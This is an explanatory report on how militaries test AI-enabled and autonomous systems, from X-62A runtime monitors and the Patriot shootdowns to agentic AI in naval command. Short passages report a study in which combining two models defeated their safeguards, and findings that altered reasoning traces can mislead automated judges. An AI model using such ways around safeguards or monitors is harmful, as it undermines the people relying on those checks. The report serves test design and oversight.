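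In September 2024, a pilot flew 14 test scenarios in five flights and tried to break the limits. When the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, the aircraft stayed between them. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the force on the aircraft exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g, because the aircraft takes a moment to respond to commands. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, but the overshoot shows that a mathematical guarantee holds for the real aircraft only as far as the model of the aircraft is accurate, so engineers should set the limits with a margin.

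A human flew all these tests, so they do not show how a learned agent would react when the system changes its commands. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a related monitor with a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a hypothetical flight test, sets out a sensible order for testing a monitor and a neural network in flight. Testers would rehearse every scenario in simulation and fly the monitor with a scripted controller as well as with the neural network. If the monitor failed with the scripted controller, they could rule out the network as the cause.

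A monitor also depends on its own sensors. If jamming shifts the drone's estimated position by 300 metres, the drone can cross the boundary by 300 metres before the monitor reacts. Evaluators have to count the monitor's interventions. If it turns the drone back on ten flights out of 100, the AI failed on those ten, even though all 100 may end safely.

### Recording what the software saw and decided

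If the drone turns away from the marked van, testers on the ground can see the turn but not its cause. Several faults could produce it, and each needs a different repair. The vision model may have missed the van, or the drone may have recognised it but miscalculated its own position. The planner may have changed course to save the battery, or the monitor may have intervened.

The Department of Defense recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which records the sensor data, the software's internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. For the drone, a useful log would contain the camera images, the detected objects with their confidence scores, the estimated position, the chosen action and every intervention by the monitor, all timestamped from the same clock and labelled with the software version. The army has to ask for this in the contract, since adding it to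 a finished product is expensive and the manufacturer may refuse access.

Test recordings can be too large to analyse easily, and a neural network's internal values often don't explain its answer. But even a log that shows only which component failed first can save developers weeks of guessing.

### AI air combat on the X-62A

DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019. In August 2020 it held a contest in which AI agents fought one another in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced pilot in a simulator. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that in December 2022, agents from four developers flew the real X-62A against simulated opponents, using simulated weapons. The programme skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which Hefron said saved a year or more. He reported no major issues but "some differences"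 from the simulations, which the announcement does not describe.

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the Air Force's official account, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of about 4,800 lines per flight. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, said in Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) that engineers uploaded changes while the aircraft waited to take off and that crews switched between versions of an agent in the air. This was a fast way to develop the agents, but the flights tested many different versions, so nobody can combine their results to estimate how reliable any one version was.

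In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and built up to head-on engagements. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, which would have put them just over a second from a collision if that was their closing speed.

Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI at any time. Kohler writes that they never had to do so during the dogfights, and Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they never had to take control during the earlier flights. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Josh Wallin's story that pilots switched off the AI because of its novel manoeuvres. Wallin may have meant other flights, or the pilots may have switched it off without strictly having to. A public log of every disengagement would settle the question.

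The programme judged the agents by whether they achieved the aims of each engagement while obeying the training rules that human pilots follow. Valpiani said there were no violations of those rules, according to The Debrief. In separate flights on two-seat L-29 jets, researchers estimated how much pilots trusted the AI by recording their physiological responses.

Officials withheld the win–loss ratio for "national security reasons". Neither DARPA's 2023 announcement nor Kohler's account gives the number of engagements or describes how much the flights differed from the simulations. The public evidence supports the claim that supervised agents can fly close to another aircraft without breaking the rules, but it does not show that they fight better than human pilots.

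Combat would also be harder than these tests. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A tests did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The Air Force has since addressed part of the sensor gap. In April 2026, agents used data from an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). Calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts.

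AI agents now also fly F-16s from the ordinary fleet, fitted with a conversion kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. When DARPA (2026) announced this in July, Valpiani said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in a real war and how far people could trust it.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft in 2025 and 2026

The Air Force intends to use this work in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The first two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42 and Anduril's YFQ-44 Fury, first flew in 2025.

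By September 2026, the Fury had flown alongside F-35 fighters, but Anduril was still working towards a demonstration in which the crewed and uncrewed aircraft would operate as a team (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*). In October, Northrop Grumman's competing Talon Blue made its first flight (Rogoway, 2026, *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown*). In November, several such aircraft flew in formation for the first time, using tactics for fighting opponents beyond visual range. Shield AI's software flew them (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

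Each of these reports describes something done for the first time, which shows that it is possible. To judge whether the aircraft are ready for service, evaluators would need to know how many attempts failed, how often people intervened and which software version flew.

*USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that the Air Force had already ordered production batches of its first two fighter drone designs when two aircraft of each design left for their first large exercise, Emerald Flag, in early December 2026. The Air Force wants at least 500 fighter drones by 2032. If the exercise exposes a software fault, an update may fix it cheaply, but a fault in the airframe or sensors could mean rebuilding aircraft already on the production line.

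### Drone boats, Anduril and learning from failure

Several American trials in 2025 went badly. In August, Reuters reported that an uncrewed boat had stalled during a Navy test off California and that a second had hit it and ridden over its deck. In a test weeks earlier, an autonomous boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters attributed the incidents to software failures and human error.

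In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported failures involving Anduril's products. More than a dozen drone boats using the company's software had stopped in the water during a Navy exercise in May. A ground test had damaged an engine on the Fury, and a test of a counter-drone system had started a fire in Oregon. Ukrainian troops had reportedly stopped using the company's Altius drones after repeated problems. Anduril replied that it improves by failing in tests.

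That is right as a description of development. A company that tests hard will record more failures than one that flies only on calm days, so the number of failures is a poor measure of the product's quality. But a failure improves a product only if someone records what happened, finds the cause, and repeats the test after the repair. For the stalled boats, that would mean logs from each boat, an explanation of why so many stopped together, and another run with at least as many boats in similar conditions. Developers should also repeat tests the boats had already passed, in case the repair broke something else.

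By this standard, the public record is mixed. The Fury flew later in 2025 and has since flown with F-35s, so the engine damage did not stop the programme, but these flights don't show what caused the damage. Press accounts of the boats describe the failures but not a successful retest. The Navy and the companies may have done all three things privately, but until they publish the results, outsiders have no good reason to conclude that the failures led to improvements.

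The reply also fits some failures better than others. A damaged engine on a test stand is a normal part of development, but troops need the drones they take into combat to work, and sailors near an experimental boat need to be protected from it. The boats also illustrate a problem with runtime assurance, since stopping is often a good backup manoeuvre for a ground robot but can put a boat in the way of those behind it.

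### What ranges cannot provide

Some faults appear only in conditions that a test range cannot create, sometimes because the range is too small. A jet flying at 250 metres a second crosses a range 50 kilometres wide in 200 seconds, which leaves little room for a fight that begins beyond visual range. DOT&E writes that American and enemy weapons have far outgrown the available airspace, and wants the ranges to negotiate more with the civil aviation authorities.

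Jamming is difficult on a test range because a strong jammer can also disrupt airliners and phones outside it, so testers need permission. The reconnaissance drone's range did not have permission to jam satellite navigation. Testers could instead feed false signals into the receiver by cable or work in a shielded chamber. Either method can show how the software responds, but a cable bypasses the antenna, and the drone cannot fly a mission in a chamber.

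DOT&E also reports that ranges need more kinds of radar and jammers that imitate modern threats, and more aircraft that can act as enemy fighters. It recommends a credible synthetic range for autonomous systems that connects real hardware and software to simulated conditions. Such a range would help with scale and secrecy, but someone would still have to validate it.

Test aircraft are scarce too. The Air Force had planned to choose three research scenarios for the X-62A's flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028 but received more than 30 proposals, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

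Safety rules written for crewed vehicles create a less obvious gap in testing because they often assume that a person can see a hazard and take over. The hypothetical neural network test relied on a safety pilot and allowed flights only in clear weather and between fixed altitudes. Those precautions are reasonable for a first flight, but if they remain in place, testers will not learn how the system performs in fog or at low altitude.

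Safety rules may even prevent a test of the reconnaissance drone's mission. A range safety officer will want a working radio link to stop the drone, while the army wants to know what the drone does without one. Testers can jam the operator's link and keep a separate, protected link that can only end the flight. They must make sure that the drone's software gets no other information through this link, or the test won't show how the drone performs on its own.

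## Testing with operators and against an opponent

On a test range, the manufacturer's engineers often prepare a drone and experienced test staff fly it. In service, a soldier with perhaps a week's training will charge the batteries, mark a vehicle on a small screen and decide whether to believe the record the drone brings back. In an operational test, that soldier uses the drone while handling other duties, and the unit has only its own radios and spare parts. An opposing force of troops playing the enemy tries to make the mission fail.

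Suppose an army company asks for 50 reconnaissance flights during a ten-day trial. On ten occasions no drone is ready, because the batteries are flat, a propeller has cracked or a software update hasn't finished. Of the 40 flights that take place, 34 succeed. The drone's success rate in the air is 85 per cent, but the company gets the information it wanted only 68 per cent of the time. Evaluators should record flat batteries as a cause but still count the failure, even though the manufacturer may say the soldiers should have charged them, because the army will send the drone to other units like this one.

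Faults in the equipment itself can also go unnoticed until this stage. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report describes how aircrews had to repeatedly restart a new infrared search pod for the Navy's F/A-18 fighter. Because the Navy had done only minimal developmental testing with representative hardware, many of the problems first appeared in integrated and operational tests. Two software updates raised the average time between failures from 4 hours to 12, short of the required 40.

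### The Pentagon's 2024 manual

The Department of Defense's manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems took effect on 9 December 2024. The table shows how the manual's main steps apply to the detector that searches aerial images for rocket launchers.

| Step | What the manual requires | Example for the launcher detector |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Testers help write terms that give them access to the training data, the trained model and the training methods | Testers can see whether all the training images came from one desert |
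| Planning | A strategy covering risks, measures, the human-machine team and monitoring after fielding | The army states how it will measure analysts' reliance on alerts |
| Preparation | Test data that the developer has not used for training, and a readiness review | The army withholds images from a new region |
| Execution | Tests of the model inside the complete system, and a record of unexpected results | Analysts use the detector at their own workstations |
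| Reporting and afterwards | A report under the Pentagon's general test rules, and support for monitoring in service | Software warns the unit when incoming images no longer resemble the test data |

The manual requires the independent test set, which developers never see, to include both familiar and unfamiliar examples, allow for erroneous inputs, and grow over time. Test plans must state whether anyone trains the model during the test, because results from before and after a change apply to different versions of the model. Evaluators also have to consider how compressing a model to fit a smaller computer, as engineers might for the drone, affects its performance.

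Testers must evaluate how well operators can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected operating envelope, and whether operators can recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. Testers must also evaluate the instructions operators receive.

The manual tells testers to define their own criteria for an adequate test and sets no minimum number of trials or acceptable error rate. It suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely the test data match the conditions of use. Its paragraph on reporting is one sentence that refers to other rules.

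The manual's scope is also narrow. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, the latter being training by trial and error. It therefore covers the launcher detector but not a language model. It could cover only part of a drone's AI, if the drone recognised vehicles with a model trained on labelled images and steered with one trained by trial and error. The Department of Defense intends to extend the manual when test procedures for the excluded types mature.

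The overhaul of test policy that DOT&E announced in March 2026 does not appear to have changed any of this yet. DAU's change log runs to April 2026, and its newest entry on operational testing is the general instruction of December 2024. A later Department of War instruction on testing cyber weapons still relies on that instruction and its companion manuals. The Pentagon has issued a new manual on developmental testing for cybersecurity (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*), but it covers a different stage of testing. A replacement could still appear soon, since the department told GAO that its deadline is the end of 2026.

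### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot air defence system shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies objects on the radar and shows the crew a symbol for each. In automatic mode, it can launch missiles unless an operator intervenes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must order the launch. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In a third incident, an American jet fired on a Patriot radar, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

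The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, a nearby Patriot battery tracked it, and the battery's computer displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew therefore thought they were under attack. They sent the coded signal that prompts a friendly aircraft to identify itself, and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

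The computer had applied its rules correctly. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because its programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide. A descending Tornado that did not answer the signal met these criteria. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado did not answer because its identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground staff had tested the encrypted mode before take-off, and it had worked. The aircraft could also have answered in an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, but the missile battery had not loaded the codes for it.

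The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly aircraft. The British summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. FlightGlobal reported that operating this way caused the misclassification. The board's account is more precise. It attributes the classification to the broad criteria and the missing reply, and says that better communications would probably have helped the crew correct it.

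Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising generic threats rather than threats specific to Iraq or false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. FlightGlobal describes the operators as newly trained, while the Ministry of Defence calls them fully trained. Both may be right, but either way the problem was what the training covered.

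US Central Command gave more weight to the aircraft's failed equipment. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news report on its findings, says the crew followed existing procedures and that investigators found no negligence. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement but listed those rules among the causes.

In April, another Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Extra approvers add little protection if they all see the same false track and have no other source of information.

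### What earlier tests could have shown

A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure in the war was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust the software. It also found that the encrypted identification system had performed badly in many earlier training exercises, so at least part of the danger was known. The British summary mentions no earlier test that combined the conditions of the Tornado's last flight, in which a friendly aircraft that could not identify itself flew towards a battery without access to the wider air picture.

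Friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Patriot destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and let six others fall where its crews expected no harm, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. Two shootdowns in that many sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000, although many of the sorties never came near a Patriot battery. By the zero-failure rule, testers would need about 60,000 friendly flights without a shootdown to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was no higher than one in 20,000.

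No army could run that test with real aircraft, but testers could have staged the rare failure in a simulation. They could have switched off a friendly aircraft's identification equipment, disconnected the crew from headquarters and watched what the crew did when the missile symbol appeared. A few dozen such runs with different crews could have shown how often a crew would fire at a friendly aircraft once the computer had misclassified it, though not the rate of shootdowns in a war.

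### The human approver as part of the test article

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output too much weight relative to other evidence. It leads to errors of commission, when someone acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, when someone misses a problem because the system raised no alert. The Tornado case was an error of commission, but it is hard to say how far bias caused it, because the crew had little other evidence and had learned to trust the computer. A clearer example would be a crew that fired despite having a full air picture.

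For a tester, the result matters more at first than the cause. The battery had a human approver, but on that night the approval did not stop the error. Whether it could have depended on the crew's training, the display, the rules of engagement, the time available and the radios, so all of these are part of the test article along with the software. If an army tests a weapon with experts who have ten minutes to decide, the results do not apply to tired conscripts who have one minute. A change to the training or the display is also a reason to test again, even if the software has not changed.

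If a manufacturer argues that a detector's false alarms are harmless because a person checks every alert, the manufacturer also needs evidence of how well people do that checking.

### Measuring a human-machine team

Testers can begin by comparing how people perform with and without the aid. For the launcher detector, 12 analysts might each examine one set of images unaided and a similar set with the detector's alerts. Half should start with the alerts, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. Testers should also run the detector alone, to see whether the analysts improve on it.

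Testers can plant errors to see what happens when the detector is wrong, which an average comparison does not show. For example, they can suppress the alert on some launchers and add a false one on some fuel tankers. The invented results below show how to read such a test.

| Image | Analysts who say "launcher" without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher with a correct alert | 80% | 95% |
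| Launcher with its alert suppressed | 80% | 55% |
| Fuel tanker with a false alert | 10% | 35% |

Correct alerts help analysts, but when the detector misses launchers, analysts overlook some that they would have found by themselves. Analysts working alone find 80 per cent of launchers. With the detector, they find 95 per cent of the launchers it flags and 55 per cent of those it misses. If the detector flags 95 per cent of launchers, the team finds about 93 per cent (0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 55). If the detector's recall falls to 60 per cent in a new region, the team finds only 79 per cent, slightly less than analysts find alone. The break-even point is a recall of 62.5 per cent, which an army could use to decide when to tell analysts to switch the alerts off.

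Planted errors have to be fairly rare, or the analysts will become suspicious and check more carefully than they would in service. If one image in 20 contains an error, 12 analysts with 200 images each will be shown 120 errors in total. The results are still evidence about only 12 people, who may all have had the same instructor. Testing more analysts is usually more informative than giving the same ones more images.

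Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied reliance in a task similar to the Patriot crews'. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice labelled as coming from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was strongest among those who knew a little about AI, and levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public and nobody's life was at stake, so the study cannot predict how often a trained crew would err. The results do suggest that a short introductory course could make operators rely on a system more, which a test team could check by planting errors before and after the course.

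Testers also need to measure the time available for operators to intervene and compare it with the time they need. Suppose a crew has 60 seconds before it must fire. The computer takes 10 seconds to classify the target and a check with headquarters takes 15, which leaves 35. If operators need 25 seconds on average to notice a wrong classification, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds and normally distributed times, about 16 per cent will run out of time. If the crew has to use a radio relay and the check takes 30 seconds, only 20 seconds remain and about 69 per cent will run out. The crew is formally in control in both cases, but a test with good communications would have shown only the lower failure rate.

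Workload affects these times, so testers should vary it. An operator who supervises one drone well may approve whatever appears on the screen when supervising six. DOT&E notes that surveys are often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and wants test teams to design them scientifically. In a common one, NASA's Task Load Index, people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure and effort. Operators should fill it in straight after each run, before they forget. Surveys measure reliance poorly, though, because an operator who has missed an error does not know it and may report a calm and successful shift. The ratings are most useful when compared with the results from planted errors.

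### Jamming, decoys and cyber attack

An opposing force that has never heard of the drone will act differently from one that has captured and studied it, so the test plan should state what the opponent knows and give it time to learn. The drone might succeed on 85 per cent of missions on the first day of a trial but only 50 per cent on the fifth, after the opponent notices that the drone loses track of vehicles under bridges. The five-day average would then be a poor forecast of the drone's performance in a long war.

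Opponents who choose their own tactics are good at finding weaknesses, but they rarely repeat an attack exactly. Scripted runs make it easier to compare versions of a drone. An army could do scripted runs first, then free play, and report the results separately.

Realism depends on details that a summary may omit. DOT&E advised the Army to test a guided rocket against jamming without terrain masking, meaning without hills or other ground features that shield the rocket from the signal. A rocket's success behind a hill doesn't show that it can resist the jammer. Testers should record how often decoys deceive the system and what the deception costs each side, because a cheap decoy that draws an expensive missile has worked even if the system then finds the real target.

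In a cyber test, an authorised red team tries to break into the system within agreed limits. Those limits can exclude the most important part of the system. DOT&E lists networks and subsystems closed to cyber testers among the limitations of recent tests. It found six of the 12 systems it assessed for survivability in fiscal 2025 to be survivable, and attributed the other results mainly to cyber weaknesses.

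For AI, the Department of Defense's manual also requires live-fire testers to include attacks on the model and its data. They must cover data poisoning (tampering with training or test data), evasion (deceiving the model in use), "interrogation" and "extraction". The manual's glossary defines extraction as retrieving information from data with AI techniques, which describes an ordinary use of AI. Security researchers usually use the term for stealing a model or its training data by sending the model many queries. A test team should settle which meaning applies before it plans the attack.

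Testers should combine these attacks with the human tests. Jamming adds to an operator's work and can remove the information the operator needs to notice a decoy. A crew might cope with a failed transponder, a broken radio link or a misleading symbol in separate trials, but fail when all three occur in the same minute, as they did for the Patriot crew.

### What the fiscal 2025 report found

DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of its 26 system evaluations in fiscal 2025, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Testing fell short partly because some systems went to units before operational testing and some test articles did not represent the fielded version. DOT&E could assess the effectiveness of 11 systems and found four (36 per cent) effective, compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years. With so few systems, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 11 to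 69 per cent, so the fall could be due to chance. These figures cover all kinds of equipment, most of it without AI.

The clearest case involving autonomy is the Army's air-launched effects programme, a family of small drones that aircraft release in flight. The drones are meant to find, deceive, jam or attack enemy air defences, alone or in a swarm that redistributes its tasks when it loses a member. The Army cancelled an operational demonstration scheduled for the summer of 2024 because the technology was immature. In July 2025 it moved the work to a purchasing route for urgent needs, and DOT&E removed the programme from its oversight list because of the change. The report gives no performance results. Cancelling the demonstration was sensible, but the change of route also removed the programme from the oversight of the office that would have judged the next one independently. According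 to POGO, a watchdog group, that office had lost more than half its staff.

Testing got further on the Navy's new mine-hunting equipment for its Littoral Combat Ships, which includes uncrewed boats that search for mines with sonar or sweep them. DOT&E could not determine whether the whole package is effective, mainly because of gaps in the data on two helicopter-borne systems that the Navy had put into service in fiscal 2016 without initial operational testing. The available analysis suggests that the uncrewed minesweeping system is still unsuitable for operations, as DOT&E had found in 2022. A Navy red team tested cybersecurity aboard one ship, but the test was too limited to show whether the package could survive an attack. In June 2025 the Secretary of the Navy nevertheless certified that the ships, with other mine-clearing units, could replace older minehunting ships and helicopters in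 the Middle East. The Navy's programme office has said it does not intend to do the remaining cyber and performance evaluations.

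## Testing language models and AI agents used in command

Commanders and their staffs now use language models to summarise reports, draft plans and suggest targets. Testers can check a model that answers one question at a time much as they check a vehicle detector, by comparing its answers with the correct ones. An AI agent is harder to test because it may take dozens of steps, using tools and saved memories, before anyone sees a result.

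*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which an agent maintains the shared map of ships and aircraft for a naval task group. Suppose a radar reports an unknown vessel at two in the morning. The agent requests a report from a patrol aircraft but not from a nearby submarine. It finds an old message from an ally, infers that the vessel is a fishing boat and saves that inference. It then sends a summary to a second agent, which plans patrol routes. When a new officer comes on watch at six, the map shows the vessel as a fishing boat.

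If an agent reports that a warship is a fishing boat, it may have picked a poor source, misread the message or drawn the wrong conclusion. Even a correct report may have been luck. Testers therefore have to examine the agent's whole course of action, which researchers call a trajectory. Two runs from the same starting point can follow different trajectories, and a week later the agent will have different memories even if nobody has changed its software.

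### Errors over many steps

An agent that gets each step of a 50-step mission right 99 per cent of the time will complete only about 61 per cent of missions without an error (0.99⁵⁰), if errors are independent. To complete 90 per cent without an error, it would need to get each step right about 99.8 per cent of the time.

Agents can also find and repair their own mistakes. If a check after each step corrects 80 per cent of errors, the error rate per step falls to 0.2 per cent and the agent completes 90 per cent of missions correctly. But if the check also introduces an error into one correct step in 200, the share of missions completed correctly drops to 71 per cent.

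Errors are often linked. Suppose the agent misreads its orders on one mission in ten and gets a tenth of that mission's steps wrong, but makes no errors on the other nine. It still gets 99 per cent of steps right on average, yet it completes 90 per cent of missions without an error. The bad missions contain about five errors each, and a check that relies on the same misreading will probably miss them. One mistake can also cause others, as when the route planner sends a patrol past the supposed fishing boat. This build-up of errors makes the bad missions harder to rescue.

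The rate per step is therefore a poor guide to mission reliability. By the zero-failure rule, 29 missions without a failure would show 90 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence. To reach the same result by testing steps separately would take about 1,420 correct steps, nearly as many as the 1,450 in those missions, and would not reveal how errors are linked.

### Eight assumptions behind existing tests

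Richard and colleagues examined whether established test methods still work for AI agents used in command. They screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 practices, such as metrics, protocols and required procedures. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. For each method, they asked what must be true of the system for the test result to be meaningful. They identified eight such assumptions, in four groups, and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

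| Group | Assumption | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and test a sample from each | The agent devises new actions from the tools it has |
| | Testers know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses what to look up |
| | The connected tools and systems stay the same | The set of tools and helper agents can grow after approval |
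| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step feeds the next, so early differences spread |
| | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new software version |
| | The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as events change |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents exchange free text that no specification covers |
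| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to stop it | Agents work faster, change over time and delegate |

The paper illustrates the first assumption with an agent that reassigns military units. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between support areas. Another moves the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Testers following a conventional plan might class both as "unit reassignment" and test only one.

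The weak part of an assurance case for these agents is the argument that links the test evidence to the claim. A team can follow every required procedure and record its results correctly, but the results may no longer describe the agent a headquarters uses.

### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues then looked for claims that testers might still be able to support. They derived ten from the first three groups of assumptions and searched for suitable methods in AI research and in industries such as aviation, medicine and finance.

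| Claim | Possible evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is fit for one stated role and setting | Scenarios sampled from a declared operating envelope | War is harder to describe in advance than road traffic |
| Evaluators can recognise a bad plan behind a good-looking answer | Step-by-step scoring of recorded actions | Human scoring is slow and automated scoring unreliable |
| Software checks dangerous actions against rules before they happen | A rule checker between the model and its tools | A commander's intent is often too vague for a rule |
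| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation | Repeated runs from the same starting state | Nobody has settled how much change should matter |
| They can find the cause and judge whether the change was justified | Logs, replays and controlled changes to memory | Few systems record where each memory came from |
| Corrections reach everything that depends on a false item, in time | Rollback and searches for dependent conclusions | Copies survive in other agents and sessions |
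| Testers can measure how the team differs from its parts | Tests of the whole team in several arrangements | The differences are often smaller than normal variation |
| They can observe and describe the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages and structured handovers | Handover standards are still emerging |
| They can trace a failure and measure how it spreads | Known faults planted at handovers | Checks may miss a false but well-formed message |
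| They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the team | Monitoring of the team's behaviour over time | Warning thresholds are unproven |

The study concludes that the public record doesn't support broad claims about how such a system will behave. It says narrower claims could be supported if certain methods mature, namely the first three in the table and the measurement of variation between runs. The rule checker looks closest to practical use, because testers can state a rule such as "send no order without an officer's approval" exactly, which they can't do for "identify the vessel correctly".

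Developers often have a second language model judge an agent's recorded steps, but this automated scoring needs particular caution. In one study, no judge did well on every type of task in the first benchmark with expert labels. In other research, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. An automated judge can help people decide which runs to read first, but it needs its own validation before anyone relies on its scores.

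Testing models one at a time can also miss risks that arise when they are combined. The study cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which two models complied with fewer than 3 per cent of malicious requests when attacked separately, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time. The combination was deliberately hostile, unlike a team that a military would design, but the result is a good reason to attack the complete system in tests.

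### The naval map from claim to missing evidence

Suppose the navy claims that its agent gives each new officer an accurate, current map. In testing, the agent correctly identifies 94 per cent of vessels over six hours, but it starts every trial with an empty memory. The agent aboard ship has been saving observations and inferences for three weeks.

The test result is sound for an agent with a cleared memory, but it doesn't support the claim about the fielded agent, which keeps its memory from earlier watches. The fielded agent may treat last week's guess about a fishing boat as an observation, and a new officer cannot tell the two apart. Existing rules don't require another test because the software version hasn't changed. Clearing the memory would restore the tested condition, but it would also remove the continuity between watches that the navy bought the agent to provide.

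A second problem appears when testers switch off a radar. The agent consults other sources, and its accuracy falls to 80 per cent. The testers cannot tell whether the missing radar or the agent's choice of replacement sources caused the fall unless they record every source it consults and repeat the trial with that choice held fixed.

The navy lacks trials in which the agent starts with weeks of memory, a record of where each saved item came from, and evidence that a correction reaches every copy of a false item. It also needs to know whether officers notice the agent's bad inferences. It could collect these data or make a narrower claim, for example that the map is accurate when the agent clears its memory every six hours and labels its inferences. The original trials would come much closer to supporting that claim.

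### Limits of the study

Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from the properties of agents and from descriptions of test methods, without testing any agents. Most of the relevant literature predates the use of agents. They read only public documents, so classified programmes may already have closed some gaps, and formal documents tend to omit informal practice. They drew their interviewees from their own contacts. Many of the proposed methods come from preprints or other industries, and nobody has validated them in command. The study largely did not assess supervisability, because that requires research on human operators, which its review did not cover.

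Human staffs also choose their sources, remember past events and delegate work, and armies judge them through training and exercises without specifying every action. That approach could work for agents too. But an army can copy one agent, along with its blind spots, to a hundred headquarters, so a mistake that would be confined to one human staff could appear at all those headquarters at once.

### A workable test procedure

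The navy could begin by limiting the mission. The agent may read eight named sources, update the map and request reports for up to 12 hours, with no more than 200 vessels in the area. It may not move ships or message anyone outside the task group.

Testers then write 20 scenarios and run each one ten times with the same model, tools and starting memory. They repeat some scenarios with several weeks of saved memory. Suppose that in 14 scenarios the agent succeeds on all ten runs, in four it succeeds on five, and in the other two it always fails. Its average success rate is 80 per cent, but the navy learns more from the results for each scenario. It can investigate or exclude the two where the agent always fails, while in the four with mixed results an officer cannot rely on any single answer. The 200 runs still cover only 20 situations, so testers would usually learn more from adding scenarios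 than from repeating these ones further.

Evaluators should score the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer. Suppose an agent reports its guess about a fishing boat to an ally, then treats the ally's copy of that report as independent confirmation. The final map may be correct, but evaluators should record a failure because the agent's confidence rests on its own guess. Scoring 200 runs by hand would take about 167 hours if each run has 50 steps and a person needs a minute per step. Evaluators could instead score a random sample by hand, use a validated automated judge for the rest, and read every run that involves a dangerous action.

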